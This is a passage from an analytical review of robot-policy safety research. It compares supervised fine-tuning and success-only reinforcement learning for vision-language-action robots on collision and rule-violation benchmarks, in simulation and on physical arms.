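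Leaving out Clutter also changes how much SFT appears to have improved safety. The table gives the violation rate among rollouts in which the robot touched a relevant object, with the last two columns calculated from Peng and colleagues' counts.

| Model | All families, before SFT | All families, after SFT | Without Clutter, before SFT | Without Clutter, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 54% | 21% | 61% | 29% |
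| π₀ | 30% | 25% | 51% | 35% |
| SmolVLA | 51% | 42% | 61% | 58% |
| GR00T N1.6 | not tested | 32% | not tested | 46% |

With Clutter removed, the same demonstrations roughly halved the rate for π₀.₅ and barely changed it for SmolVLA. The models differ in their pretraining and in which parts of the network the fine-tuning changed, so the experiment does not show why the effects differed.

Imitation can fail to teach some rules, such as those about the order of steps. In every Lid demonstration, the lid goes on before the container leaves the table. GR00T completed the task in 8 of 90 rollouts and broke this rule in all 8.

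The timing of violations suggests that better policies get further before committing one. In every family with violations, SmolVLA's median violation came within the first 5% of the time remaining after it first touched an object. For π₀ and π₀.₅ in the Stack family, the median came about a quarter of the way through that period. These two policies had learned to reach the objects without immediately upsetting them, but not to handle them safely throughout.

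### More demonstrations, and rules in the instruction

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned π₀.₅ on 8, 20, 32 or 40 demonstrations per task in two task families to see whether more data would help. In Clutter, safe success rose from 64% with 8 demonstrations to 80% with 40. In Cabinet, it was 1%, 4%, 1% and 0% as the number of demonstrations grew. The Cabinet violation rate after contact was 73% before fine-tuning, based on just 19 rollouts. After fine-tuning, it was 35%, 32%, 42% and 30%, in the same order. The first eight demonstrations per task seem to have brought most of that improvement.

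This is fairly weak evidence that more of the same data cannot close the gap. Clutter had no violations to reduce, so the safety finding comes from one model in one family, with 105 rollouts at each setting. Cabinet is also an extreme case, a multi-stage task that can last almost five minutes and that the policy hardly ever finished. Stack or Jar would have been a better test, because π₀.₅ completes about 30% of its rollouts there but often breaks the rules.

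Peng and colleagues also stated the rule in the instruction during both training and testing. For Jar, they added text telling the robot to keep the jar on the table until its hinge was closed, because lifting an open jar would spill the contents. This plain-language version reduced the violation rate after contact by 11 to 13 percentage points for each of the three models tested. Writing the rule as a logical formula reduced it by 3 to 8 points.

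The benefit did not include more safe successes. In 78 Jar rollouts, π₀.₅ had 21 safe successes without the rule, 19 with the plain-language rule and 11 with the formula. The plain-language rule mainly turned unsafe failures into safe failures, reducing unsafe failures from 26 to 13. In Stack, the plain-language rule raised the violation rate after contact by about 8 points for π₀.₅ and 7 points for GR00T.

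The results may be mixed because all the Jar demonstrations obey the rule and come with essentially the same rule text, so the network can reproduce them equally well whether or not the text affects its actions.

### Results on a physical arm

Peng and colleagues ran the three strongest fine-tuned models on a physical Franka arm, in one Clutter scene and one shortened Cabinet scene. In the original Clutter arrangement, π₀.₅ succeeded safely in 26 of 30 rollouts, close to its 24 of 30 in simulation. After the researchers changed the target's appearance or moved the objects, π₀.₅ broke the rule in 17 of 30 physical rollouts and in none of the simulated ones. It still completed the task in 14 of those 17.

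Across twelve combinations of model, scene and condition, simulated and physical results correlated at 0.88 for safe success but only 0.09 for the violation rate. Part of the mismatch may come from scoring, since a human operator judged the physical rollouts and the software monitor judged the simulated ones. The physical scenes were also only approximate copies of the simulated ones. Still, the absence of violations in simulated Clutter was clearly a poor predictor of what happened on the real table.

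### What ManiGuard can say about SFT and RL

Peng and colleagues tested only pretrained and SFT policies, so their results cannot show whether RL would have done better. An RL policy might have broken fewer rules on these tasks, or it might have struggled to learn the long ones. A fair comparison needs both methods on the same tasks. Work on SafeLIBERO, a safety version of LIBERO, makes this kind of comparison, using an SFT baseline trained on collision-free demonstrations.

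Because ManiGuard's completion rates were low, it is also unclear whether a more competent SFT policy would be safe. The LIBERO results suggest that competence is not enough. Fan and colleagues tested 13 SFT policies that completed more than 90% of their LIBERO rollouts but still broke a limit in 18% to 28% of rollouts. But those policies had not trained on demonstrations filtered by these limits, so the result doesn't show how a competent policy would behave after curation like ManiGuard's.

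### Corrective demonstrations

The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that ordinary demonstrations contain too few recovery examples, and filtering for clean successes worsens this shortage. Corrective demonstrations supply the missing examples and work with the standard SFT loss.

*CARE* (2026) starts with 100 rollouts and models how the failed ones went wrong at each stage of the task. It then generates new failure states that follow the same patterns. A motion planner in simulation, or a person steering the real robot, demonstrates a short correction from each state. During deployment, a separate monitor controls when the policy receives a corrective instruction.

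*RECALL* (2026) instead looks for states where the policy is highly uncertain. It resets the simulator to those states, records an expert finishing the task from there, and fine-tunes with the same loss as before. For comparison, it collects an equal number of demonstrations from the normal starting positions, since extra demonstrations of any kind might improve the policy.

Both methods begin recording after the error. If a demonstration included the mistake as well as the repair, SFT would train the policy to reproduce both.

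A correction can also be dangerous. *FailSafe* (2025) creates failures by disturbing successful movements, and notes that reversing the disturbance could drive the gripper into the object. It therefore looks for several candidate corrections and checks that they work before adding them to the data. A correction that gets the task back on track can still cause new damage, for example if the arm picks up a dropped cup but sweeps a glass aside, so a developer would need to filter corrections for safety too. Human corrections can also be used in RL while the robot practises.

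### Learning from unsafe examples

The clearest measured gain in physical safety from unsafe examples comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than SFT. Fan and colleagues collected 1,600 rollouts from π₀.₅ on one of the LIBERO task suites and formed 607 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe successful rollout from the same starting state. They then trained the policy with DPO, which makes the safe rollout in each pair more likely relative to the unsafe one. Across three training runs, the average share of rollouts without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

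Training on these pairs removed almost two-fifths of the violations. But the comparison was with the original policy, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the unsafe examples and how much from further training on the policy's own safe successes. An SFT run on only the safe half of each pair would help separate the two effects.

SFT can teach a policy to refuse hazardous tasks if the demonstrations show refusals as well as completed safe tasks. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots refuse harmful instructions, rather than whether they avoid collisions. It paired safe tasks with hazardous ones that needed nearly the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. SFT on the safe tasks alone also made the policies better at completing the hazardous ones. Adding an equal number of demonstrations in which the arm approached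 and then withdrew cut π₀'s hazardous completions from 33% to 4% in simulation and from 39.6% to 0.4% on a real arm, with little change in its success on the safe tasks.

In those data, the correct movement changes with the hazard, so the policy must respond to the hazard to match every demonstration. A similar dataset for collisions might pair scenes that differ only in whether a glass stands in the way, with demonstrations that detour only when the glass is there. This would teach the robot to detour because of the glass, but not how close to the glass it can safely pass.

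## Reinforcement learning rewarded only for task success

Two sets of simulated experiments tested a policy before and after RL that rewarded only task success. They suggest that this kind of RL helps a robot complete more tasks but does little to make its successful attempts safer. Total unsafe contact fell by almost a third in one task and tripled in another.

Neither set of experiments gives the imitation policy an equal amount of extra SFT, so the experiments show what RL adds to a policy but not whether more demonstrations would have worked as well.

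### Mobile manipulation in simulated homes

Safety-CHORES, the benchmark Zhang and colleagues built for SafeVLA, puts a wheeled robot with one arm in computer-generated houses. One camera faces the direction of travel and another covers the arm. At each step the policy picks one of 20 actions, such as moving 20 cm, turning 6 or 30 degrees, shifting the arm by 2 or 10 cm, or picking something up. In the navigation task, the robot has to find an object in the house. In the pick-up task, it starts in front of a surface and has to lift an object from it. The fetch task combines the two. A rollout fails if it exceeds 600 steps. The tests use 171 to 200 scenes per task, in houses the policies did not see in training.

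A program checks for the benchmark's five hazards and adds to the safety cost when it detects one. It finds precarious objects, for instance, by giving every object a tiny push and marking those that move. A blind-spot violation is a collision with an obstacle that has left the cameras' view. A corner violation is a collision in a place where the robot can reach few of the surrounding points.

In the main comparison, the imitation policy, SPOC-DINOv2, learned from expert movements in simulated houses. FLaRe trains this policy further with RL that rewards only task performance. The last column below is the mean cost divided by the success rate.

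| Task | Policy | Success rate | Cumulative cost | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | SPOC-DINOv2 | 0.43 | 13.50 | 31 |
| Navigation | FLaRe | 0.822 | 12.36 | 15 |
| Pick-up | SPOC-DINOv2 | 0.86 | 10.29 | 12 |
| Pick-up | FLaRe | 0.912 | 7.08 | 8 |
| Fetch | SPOC-DINOv2 | 0.14 | 13.97 | 100 |
| Fetch | FLaRe | 0.605 | 43.36 | 72 |

In navigation, RL nearly doubled the success rate but lowered the cost by only 8%. Even that small fall is doubtful, because two other tables in the same paper, which appear to cover the same task, list FLaRe's cost as 12.01 and 13.02. FLaRe's reported cost therefore varies between tables by about as much as the two policies' costs differ.

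The total also combines hazards whose costs changed in opposite directions. RL reduced the blind-spot cost from 5.05 to 3.73 and the cost of contact with dangerous equipment from 0.22 to 0.02. The corner cost rose slightly, from 7.45 to 7.79, as did the cost of disturbing fragile items, from 0.21 to 0.25. Corners and blind spots account for about 95% of the total for both policies. The cumulative cost in this benchmark therefore mostly reflects how often the robot bumps into doors, walls and furniture, and it would barely change if a policy knocked over twice as many fragile objects.

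Pick-up improves most clearly: after RL, its cost is 31% lower and its success rate is slightly higher. The robot starts next to its target, so it has little chance to get stuck on the way. Rewarding success may help here because a robot that disturbs the objects around its target can also lose the target, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Why the cost tripled in fetch

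Fetch shows that a policy can become much more capable while doing more damage, possibly because the robot is active for longer. A policy that gives up early or never reaches the object has few chances to hit anything, as with the unadapted VLAs in ManiGuard. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues report success and cost for these policies but not how long their rollouts lasted.

That explanation would require SPOC-DINOv2's rollouts to have been much shorter than FLaRe's. If every FLaRe rollout had run to the 600-step limit, FLaRe's cost would have been 7.2 per 100 steps, and SPOC-DINOv2 would have had the same rate only if its rollouts averaged 193 steps. That is possible, since the robot can end a rollout itself. But successful FLaRe rollouts probably finished before the limit, which would make FLaRe's rate higher and require SPOC-DINOv2's rollouts to be even shorter.

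Other imitation policies on the same task complicate the comparison. Two use a different visual encoder, SigLip, and two more also receive a box drawn around the target object, which an ordinary robot would not have.

| Policy on fetch | Training | Success rate | Cumulative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC-DINOv2 | imitation | 0.14 | 13.97 |
| SPOC-SigLip-S | imitation | 0.14 | 32.41 |
| SPOC-SigLip-L | imitation, more data | 0.135 | 41.39 |
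| SPOC-SigLip-S with target box | imitation | 0.597 | 40.11 |
| SPOC-SigLip-L with target box | imitation, more data | 0.561 | 26.61 |
| FLaRe | imitation, then RL | 0.605 | 43.36 |

The SigLip policies without target boxes fail as often as SPOC-DINOv2, but their costs are two to three times as high. Low success therefore does not guarantee low cost, and FLaRe happened to start from the imitation policy with the lowest cost in the table. RL tripled that policy's cost, but it might have changed the cost much less if it had started from SPOC-SigLip-L, which already had a cost of 41.

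The target boxes also show that a policy can complete many more fetch tasks without tripling its cost. They raised success about fourfold for both SigLip policies, while the cost rose by 24% for the smaller policy and fell by 36% for the larger one.

RL looks better when safety cost is divided by the number of successes. The safety cost per completed fetch task fell from 100 to 72, which would matter to an owner who lets the robot retry until it succeeds. But retrying is not always possible, because the robot may have broken the object or blocked its own way. Someone standing in the kitchen would also care more about the safety cost per attempt, which rose.

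The fetch result shows that raising success does not always lower cost, even though FLaRe's cost and success have a correlation of −0.39. That correlation compares rollouts of the same policy, in which the costly ones tend to be failures, but RL changes the policy and can raise the cost of both successes and failures. The correlation is also fairly weak, with success accounting for only about 15% of the variation in cost.

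Zhang and colleagues do not report how many successes were free of violations, so their results cannot show whether a completed task was more likely to be safe after RL, but the tabletop experiments can.

### Tabletop tasks with an obstacle

Objects rarely get in the arm's way in the ordinary LIBERO tasks, so *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 of them to make SafeLIBERO. The tasks come from four suites: Spatial varies where the object starts, Goal varies where it has to go, Object varies which object the robot must move, and Long requires two placements in a row. The obstacle stands near the target at Level I and in the path of the movement at Level II. Each task has 50 randomised arrangements per level, giving 800 rollouts at each level.

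A collision does not end the rollout, so a robot can knock the obstacle over and still succeed. Sometimes a collision causes the task to fail, for example when the fallen obstacle hides the target. Both levels use a single obstacle that stays still unless the robot hits it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) adds a third level with moving obstacles, but the RL comparison below does not include it.

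*DetAug* (2026) describes several SafeLIBERO tasks as infeasible because every recorded movement for handling the object would hit the obstacle. This could limit how much any method can improve. But no task was impossible for the SFT policy in the comparison below, which had at least four safe successes in 50 attempts at each task and level.

*SafeDojo* (2026), which introduces a constrained RL method of the same name, also tests three methods that reward only success. All start from the same SFT checkpoint, OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on collision-free SafeLIBERO demonstrations. PPO trains in the ordinary simulator, while WMPO and WoVR train in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the robot would see after a proposed action. All the methods train only on Level I, so Level II tests them on obstacle positions absent from their training.

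The starting policy already avoided collisions in 64% of Level I rollouts and 71% of Level II rollouts. In an earlier test by Hu, Liu and colleagues, π₀.₅ fine-tuned on ordinary LIBERO avoided collisions in only 17% of rollouts across the two levels. The two policies differ in more than their demonstrations, but the size of the gap suggests that the starting policy learned a good deal about avoiding obstacles from SFT on collision-free examples, before RL began.

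### More safe successes, but no safer success

The table gives SafeDojo's success and safe success rates. The last two columns come from calculations on its published figures.

| Level | Method | Success | Safe success | Safe share of successes | Rollouts with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | SFT | 52.12% | 39.00% | 74.8% | 36.1% |
| I | PPO | 54.12% | 39.88% | 73.7% | 38.6% |
| I | WMPO | 60.62% | 44.88% | 74.0% | 35.6% |
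| I | WoVR | 50.62% | 37.62% | 74.3% | 40.5% |
| II | SFT | 52.12% | 43.38% | 83.2% | 29.4% |
| II | PPO | 52.12% | 43.25% | 83.0% | 29.6% |
| II | WMPO | 55.75% | 46.12% | 82.7% | 31.8% |
| II | WoVR | 50.12% | 44.00% | 87.8% | 25.8% |

On Level I, about a quarter of each of the four policies' successes involved a collision. For example, WMPO succeeded in 485 of 800 rollouts, compared with 417 for SFT. Of the 68 additional successes, 47 were safe and 21 were not. RL therefore increased the number of tasks completed safely, but not the proportion of completed tasks that were safe.

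The overall collision rate hardly changed either, going from 36.1% before WMPO to 35.6% after. Unsafe failures fell from 23.0% to 19.9% of rollouts, while unsafe successes rose from 13.1% to 15.8%, so a larger share of the collisions occurred in successful rollouts. WMPO reduced the average time in contact with the obstacle from 18.2 to 15.4 steps per rollout, but PPO and WoVR increased it to 19.4 and 20.2.

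The ideal case of RL on success alone would produce a nearly constant safe share. The Spatial suite at Level I tests this best because RL raised success substantially there, from 29.5% with SFT to 54.0% with WMPO and 53.5% with WoVR. The safe share was 76% with SFT, 76% with WMPO and 75% with WoVR.

WMPO's overall safe share does not hide an improvement within the suites, as it could have if RL had added most of its successes on tasks where collisions are common. If WMPO had kept the SFT policy's safe share in each of the four Level I suites, its overall share would have been 73.8%, almost the same as the 74.0% it achieved.

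Results on individual tasks varied much more. When the robot had to put soup and cream cheese in a basket at Level I, PPO raised success from 60% to 72% but lowered safe success from 24% to 14%. When it had to move a bowl from beside a small dish to a plate, PPO raised success from 20% to 38% and safe success from 10% to 32%. Each figure comes from 50 rollouts, and large changes in both directions are easy to find among 16 tasks, so these results are weak evidence that RL makes one kind of task safer and another more dangerous.

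### How much the small gaps mean

With 800 rollouts per method, two success rates or two safe success rates can easily differ by up to about 5 percentage points by chance. PPO's gain of 0.9 points in safe success on Level I, which comes from seven rollouts, and WoVR's loss of 1.4 points are both well within that range. WMPO's gains of 8.5 points in success and 5.9 points in safe success are harder to attribute to chance.

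On Level II, no RL method differs from SFT by more than 5 points in success or safe success. WMPO's safe success rate is 2.75 points above SFT's. This may be a real benefit carried over from Level I, but the test is too small to confirm it.

The safe share is less precise because it uses only the successful rollouts. The margin of error for comparing two methods is about 6 points on Level I, so the experiment could have missed a rise from 75% to 80%, though it is stronger evidence against a large improvement. WoVR's higher share on Level II, 87.8% compared with 83.2%, is close to the limit of what chance could explain. Most of that difference comes from the Spatial suite, where WoVR's safe share was 91% and SFT's was 77%. RL without a safety cost may therefore sometimes produce safer routes.

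These margins cover only chance variation between test rollouts. Repeating RL training with another random seed can also produce a different policy. SafeDojo's tables give one value per method and no spread across training runs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### How well the baselines represent RL

Researchers proposing a rival method ran both comparisons, so they had more reason to tune their own method than the baselines. A badly tuned baseline could make success-only RL look less useful or less safe than it is. Shared starting policies reduce this problem but do not remove it.

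SafeDojo gave every baseline the same number of policy updates as its own method, between 20 and 100. This is fair for a fixed-budget comparison, but it may have stopped some baselines too early. PPO's success rate hardly changed from SFT's at either level, so its safe share is weak evidence of how PPO would affect safety once it had learned the tasks well. WoVR's success rate in the Object suite at Level I fell from 50.5% to 29.0%, which looks more like a training failure than a general property of RL.

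Among the world-model methods, WMPO trained a separate policy for each task, while WoVR trained one policy for each suite of four tasks. WMPO's greater specialisation may explain some of its advantage over WoVR.

A third set of results initially seems relevant but does not separate SFT from RL. Tayal and Nambi compare ShieldVLA with an "unconstrained VLA", which they define as standard fine-tuning without a safety mechanism. They say that all methods had the same number of interactions with the environment, which suggests RL. The figures on Safety-CHORES look more like imitation, however:

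| Policy | Navigation success | Navigation cost | Fetch success | Fetch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained VLA | 0.45 | 13.2 | 0.15 | 14.1 |
| SPOC-DINOv2 | 0.43 | 13.50 | 0.14 | 13.97 |
| FLaRe | 0.822 | 12.36 | 0.605 | 43.36 |

Tayal and Nambi count only safe successes, but that cannot explain why their unconstrained VLA's cost on the fetch task is a third of FLaRe's. On another of their benchmarks, a small wheeled robot in a simulated room, the unconstrained VLA's success rate is 0.30, which is also the approximate figure they give for a policy trained by imitation alone. Treating this baseline as success-only RL would make RL look much less capable than FLaRe was, with a much lower cost on fetch.

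### Results with a physical obstacle

SafeDojo also includes a small comparison of methods on Franka arms. A box stood between the object and its destination in five tasks: moving a bowl to a plate, selecting an apple, putting bread in a toaster, stacking blocks, and stacking blocks with two arms. Each method had ten attempts at each task. A success counted as safe only if the robot never touched the box.

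| Method | Successes out of 50 | Safe successes | Unsafe successes | Safe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| PPO | 18 | 7 | 11 | 39% |
| WMPO | 26 | 9 | 17 | 35% |
| WoVR | 33 | 11 | 22 | 33% |

Here RL greatly increased the number of completed tasks, but the robot hit the box in most of the additional successes. WoVR had 23 more successes than SFT, and only 6 of them were safe. Unlike in simulation, the share of successes that were safe fell with every RL method.

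Much of that fall comes from the two stacking tasks. SFT never completed either, so they could not lower its safe share. The three RL methods completed them 19 times in total and touched the box in 17 of those successes. On the other three tasks, the safe share was 50% for both SFT and PPO, 40% for WMPO and 42% for WoVR. With so few trials, these differences could easily be due to chance. RL seems to have taught the robot to complete harder tasks without teaching it to avoid the box while doing so.

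The results also don't show whether RL caused more collisions overall. WoVR hit the box in at least 22 of 50 trials, since 22 of its successes were unsafe. The SFT policy hit it in at least 5, but it also failed 40 times, and SafeDojo does not report how many of those failures involved contact. If 17 or more did, it may have hit the box as often as WoVR.

SafeDojo adapted its own method to the physical arms with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, mixed with simulated data, but does not explain how it adapted PPO, WMPO and WoVR. Differences in adaptation could explain part of the gap between the simulated and physical results.

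A contact count also cannot show whether RL made the arm hit harder or move faster. Zhang and colleagues' physical demonstration does not show this either, because it used their constrained policy and did not measure force or speed before and after RL.

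## Unfamiliar conditions and impossible tasks

RL could make a robot safer by teaching it to recover from mistakes, even if the reward doesn't include safety. Clean demonstrations rarely include a recovery, but an RL policy makes mistakes throughout training. When it misses a cup, reopens the gripper and then succeeds, the update makes that correction more likely. A robot that corrects small errors should get jammed or knock things over less often.

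There is good evidence, at least in simulation, that RL improves recovery, but much less that better recovery reduces damage. In some tests, a robot that kept trying did far more damage than one trained only by imitation.

### Recovery on a simulated tabletop

Liu and colleagues tested recovery with a simulated WidowX arm that had to put a named object on a plate. They trained one copy of OpenVLA by SFT on 16,000 planner demonstrations, after finding that using up to 64,000 brought little further improvement. Another copy was trained on 140 demonstrations and then with PPO. They varied the object, the table's appearance and the starting positions during training, then tested both policies under changes that neither had seen.

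The table averages their results within each group of tests. The last two columns show how far each policy's success fell relative to its success in training conditions.

| Test conditions | SFT success | RL success | SFT drop | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| Visual changes (5 tests) | 64.2% | 76.6% | 18% | 18% |
| Changed objects, receptacles or wording (7 tests) | 54.0% | 72.8% | 31% | 22% |
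| Changed positions and disturbances (3 tests) | 39.8% | 78.3% | 49% | 17% |

Liu and colleagues describe the two policies as comparable in training conditions, but their detailed results show a gap of almost 16 percentage points. They also call the policies comparable under visual changes, where the relative drops in performance were similar but RL still completed more tasks. On a combined test of unseen objects and tables, they report that RL did 42.6% better, which appears to be a relative gain.

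The largest differences came when the arm or the object was out of position. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, SFT succeeded in 33.9% of rollouts and RL in 79.7%. When the simulator moved the object at the fifth step, SFT succeeded in 28.6% and RL in 74.5%.

In rollouts that Liu and colleagues picked as illustrations, the SFT policy repeatedly dropped the object just after grasping it under heavy visual noise, while the RL policy completed the placement. The SFT policy also kept trying to grasp an unfamiliar object it already held. The RL policy recovered from failed grasps and followed the object after it moved. These examples don't show how often each behaviour occurred.

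During training, the RL policy also moved through more of the workspace and turned its gripper to a wider range of angles than the SFT policy, which stayed close to the planner's paths. Liu and colleagues think this wider experience explains much of RL's advantage when positions change.

### Whether recovery also prevents damage

Liu and colleagues did not measure how the wider motion affected safety. It could help when a glass blocks the usual approach, because the robot has practised others. It could also carry the arm over parts of the table that no demonstrator crossed, where someone may have put a hand. If a policy keeps to a few narrow paths, those paths are easier to inspect and fence off.

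Failure to recover is not always dangerous. If the object has moved and the SFT policy closes its gripper on empty air, the task fails but nothing breaks. An RL policy that turns back for the object may complete the task, but it has to move past the other objects on the table again and could hit them.

The closest thing to a safety measure in these experiments is how often the robot grasped the object but didn't keep hold of it. The published averages imply that this happened in 5.9% of SFT rollouts and 5.7% of RL rollouts across the 15 changed conditions, and in 8.0% and 6.1% respectively in the three tests with changed positions and disturbances. RL therefore completed many more tasks without losing its grip more often. This is mildly reassuring about dropped objects, but the figures don't cover collisions. One test put an unused second receptacle on the table, but the results don't include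 whether the arm hit it.

### How much of the advantage comes from RL

Poyarkov and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger SFT policy, which they got by training on only 2,000 demonstrations and stopping early. They also tried several ways of combining the two methods. The table gives success rates.

| Training | Training conditions | Changed positions and disturbances | Changed objects or wording | Visual changes |
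|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82% | 46% | 60% | 74% |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 92% | 82% | 75% | 76% |
| SFT, then PPO for 1 million steps | 87% | 51% | 69% | 78% |
| PPO with a KL penalty, 1 million steps | 93% | 79% | 76% | 76% |

The better SFT policy did nearly as well as RL under visual changes, so part of RL's original lead there probably came from comparison with a weak baseline. RL still led by 36 points under changed positions and disturbances.

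When PPO continued from the fully fine-tuned SFT policy, success under changed positions and disturbances rose only from 46% to 51%. PPO with a KL penalty, starting from a policy trained on few demonstrations, reached 79% after the same number of RL steps. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that a policy that closely fits the demonstrations may be harder for RL to change. They used only one or two training seeds per method, but the result is a warning for developers who expect RL to teach recovery after thorough SFT.

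Better data might also give SFT some of RL's advantage. In experiments on vision-language models rather than robots, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) found that SFT on examples of medium difficulty slightly outperformed GRPO on unfamiliar tests. Removing only the hardest examples improved SFT further, and it beat GRPO by 2.62% on a 7-billion-parameter model. This suggests RL's advantage may come partly from which examples it learns from.

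SFT can also use the robot's own successful attempts, as iRe-VLA does. In the SFT baseline of *World-Gymnast* (2026), the robot practises in a world model, a vision-language model selects the successful rollouts, and the next round of SFT mixes them in equal parts with the original demonstrations. The training data can then include successful recoveries, whereas Liu and colleagues' SFT policy learned only from a planner.

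Adding training objectives for visual robustness can improve on RL alone. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) reports that OpenVLA trained with PPO succeeded in 77.9% of rollouts under unfamiliar textures, lighting, target positions and clutter, and in 87.0% with the added objectives. These figures measure task success, so they don't show whether the arm also avoided the clutter.

RL also improves newer policies, although the clearest figures come from familiar conditions. In *π_RL* (2025), π₀.₅ succeeded in 98.3% of rollouts after training on a few LIBERO demonstrations and then with RL, compared with 96.9% after SFT on the full dataset. For the older π₀, *π-StepNFT* (2026) lists a gain from 57.6% to 96.0% when PPO follows SFT on a few demonstrations. Shi and colleagues also found higher success on physical arms with RL and simulated practice than with SFT, but they did not measure collisions.

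### When trying again cannot work

Retrying helps only if the task is possible. In the cup task, it would not help if somebody had locked the drawer. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of when robots should decline instructions, includes tasks that cannot succeed because the object is missing, the action is physically impossible, the robot lacks the necessary ability, or the instruction contradicts itself.

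Suppose each attempt to open the drawer has a 30% chance of success and causes one collision. A robot that makes up to ten attempts will succeed 97% of the time and cause 3.2 collisions on average. A robot that makes up to two attempts will succeed 51% of the time and cause 1.7 collisions on average. If the drawer is locked, the first robot will cause ten collisions and the second will cause two.

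Rewarding only success gives a robot no incentive to stop trying. Another attempt at a possible task can only raise the chance of a reward. When the task is impossible, every rollout gets zero reward, so a rollout in which the robot hits a drawer ten times has the same advantage as one in which it stops after the first attempt.

Zhang and colleagues gave robots new goals and unfamiliar instructions that made almost every rollout fail. Mean cumulative safety cost was 14.63 for SPOC, the imitation policy; 71.68 for FLaRe, which had further RL training for task success; and 2.20 for SafeVLA, whose RL training also limited safety cost. SPOC's cost was close to its usual level on navigation and fetch tasks, but FLaRe's was far above even its 43.36 on ordinary fetch tasks.

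The baselines often collided repeatedly while making no progress. SafeVLA tended to explore cautiously for a while and then mostly stop moving if it found no way forward. Zhang and colleagues do not report how long the rollouts lasted, so it is unclear how much of SafeVLA's lower cost came from careful movement rather than from stopping earlier. A robot that stopped too readily would also fail possible tasks, but SafeVLA still completed 86.5% of ordinary navigation tasks.

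The test does not isolate the effect of impossible tasks, because the robots may also have failed to understand the instructions, and a more capable policy might have achieved some of the goals. FLaRe's high cost could therefore reflect confusion as well as persistence.

### Unfamiliar instructions and unfamiliar rooms

A separate navigation test, with achievable goals but reworded instructions, suggests that confusion matters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, the results changed as follows.

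| Policy | Success, original wording | Success, synonyms | Cost, original wording | Cost, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 43% | 34% | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| FLaRe | 82% | 57% | 12.4 | 41.5 |
| SafeVLA | 87% | 75% | 1.9 | 2.5 |

FLaRe's cost more than tripled even though it still completed most tasks. The extra failures alone probably do not explain the increase. If each had a cost of 71.68, as in the near-impossible tests, and replaced a zero-cost success, the average would have risen by about 18, but it rose by 29. Either these failures had even higher costs, or the cost of other rollouts rose too.

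Unfamiliar rooms did not have the same effect. On DivScene, a set of 81 types of simulated scene that differ from the training homes, FLaRe succeeded in 37% of rollouts with a mean cost of 10.5, while SPOC succeeded in 28% with a cost of 14.4. Success-only RL (FLaRe) was therefore somewhat safer here than imitation (SPOC), despite failing most of the time. SafeVLA succeeded in 39% with a cost of 1.0.

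Persistence alone does not easily explain FLaRe's results, since FLaRe also had many failures on DivScene in which it could have persisted. One possibility is that a robot in a strange room still has the right target, while a robot that misinterprets the instruction may search for something it will never recognise. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. These results are a reason for developers to test collisions with reworded and impossible instructions separately from collisions in new rooms.

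SafeVLA's cost also stayed low when its instructions made little sense. Garbled text reduced its navigation success to 30%, with a cost of 2.5, and reordering the instruction reduced success to 20%, with a cost of 1.3. These tests did not include the other two policies, so the size of SafeVLA's advantage under these conditions is unknown.

### Changed colours, lighting and materials

Safe behaviour learned in simulation is not much use if it fails when a room looks different. Zhang and colleagues tested SafeVLA with changes to the lighting, the materials of objects, and the colours of walls, floors and other room surfaces. Tayal and Nambi later tested it again under changed colours and lighting, alongside their own ShieldVLA, which uses a learned safety critic during training. The table gives cumulative costs, with the source of the SafeVLA figures in brackets.

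| Task and condition | SafeVLA (Zhang and colleagues) | SafeVLA (Tayal and Nambi) | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, unchanged | 1.85 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Navigation, colour | 3.10 | 3.42 | 1.17 |
| Navigation, lighting | 2.49 | 2.33 | 0.91 |
| Navigation, material | 2.98 | not tested | not tested |
| Navigation, combined | 3.21 | 3.27 | 0.77 |
| Fetch, unchanged | 8.98 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Fetch, colour | 15.34 | 15.1 | 6.20 |
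| Fetch, lighting | 8.52 | 8.33 | 6.33 |
| Fetch, material | 8.24 | not tested | not tested |
| Fetch, combined | 12.50 | 12.66 | 7.18 |

In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the visual changes raised SafeVLA's average safety cost by 59% in navigation and 24% in fetch, while success fell by only 4.2 and 2.5 percentage points, respectively. In the pick-up task, new colours raised the safety cost from 0.37 to 1.82, again with little loss of success. A developer who monitored only task completion could easily miss this loss of safety.

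Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as limited, and the costs stayed well below FLaRe's in unchanged scenes. But every visual change raised the navigation cost above the budget of about 2.3 they had set for training. Neither group tested SPOC or FLaRe under the same changes, so it is unclear whether SafeVLA's safety was more or less fragile than theirs.

The second test supports the first, with very similar costs. This is a little surprising, because Tayal and Nambi chose their own colours and lighting and left materials out of the combined condition. Both groups found that new colours alone raised the fetch cost more than the combined changes did, but neither explains why.

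ShieldVLA handled the visual changes better than SafeVLA. Its average safety cost in navigation fell by 0.49, while SafeVLA's rose by 1.19. In fetch, both costs rose, ShieldVLA's by about 1.1 and SafeVLA's by about 3.1. ShieldVLA's safe success rate in navigation stayed between 64% and 70%, compared with 68% in unchanged scenes, so its lower cost there did not come from abandoning tasks.

Tayal and Nambi suggest that the safety critic becomes more cautious when the images are unfamiliar and steers the robot towards recovery sooner. This seems to conflict with their design, in which the critic guides the policy only during training. The policy may instead have learned to leave more room around obstacles, which would help when its vision is less accurate. Measuring the robot's distance from obstacles before and after the visual changes would help test this explanation.

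## Penalties, preferences and cost budgets

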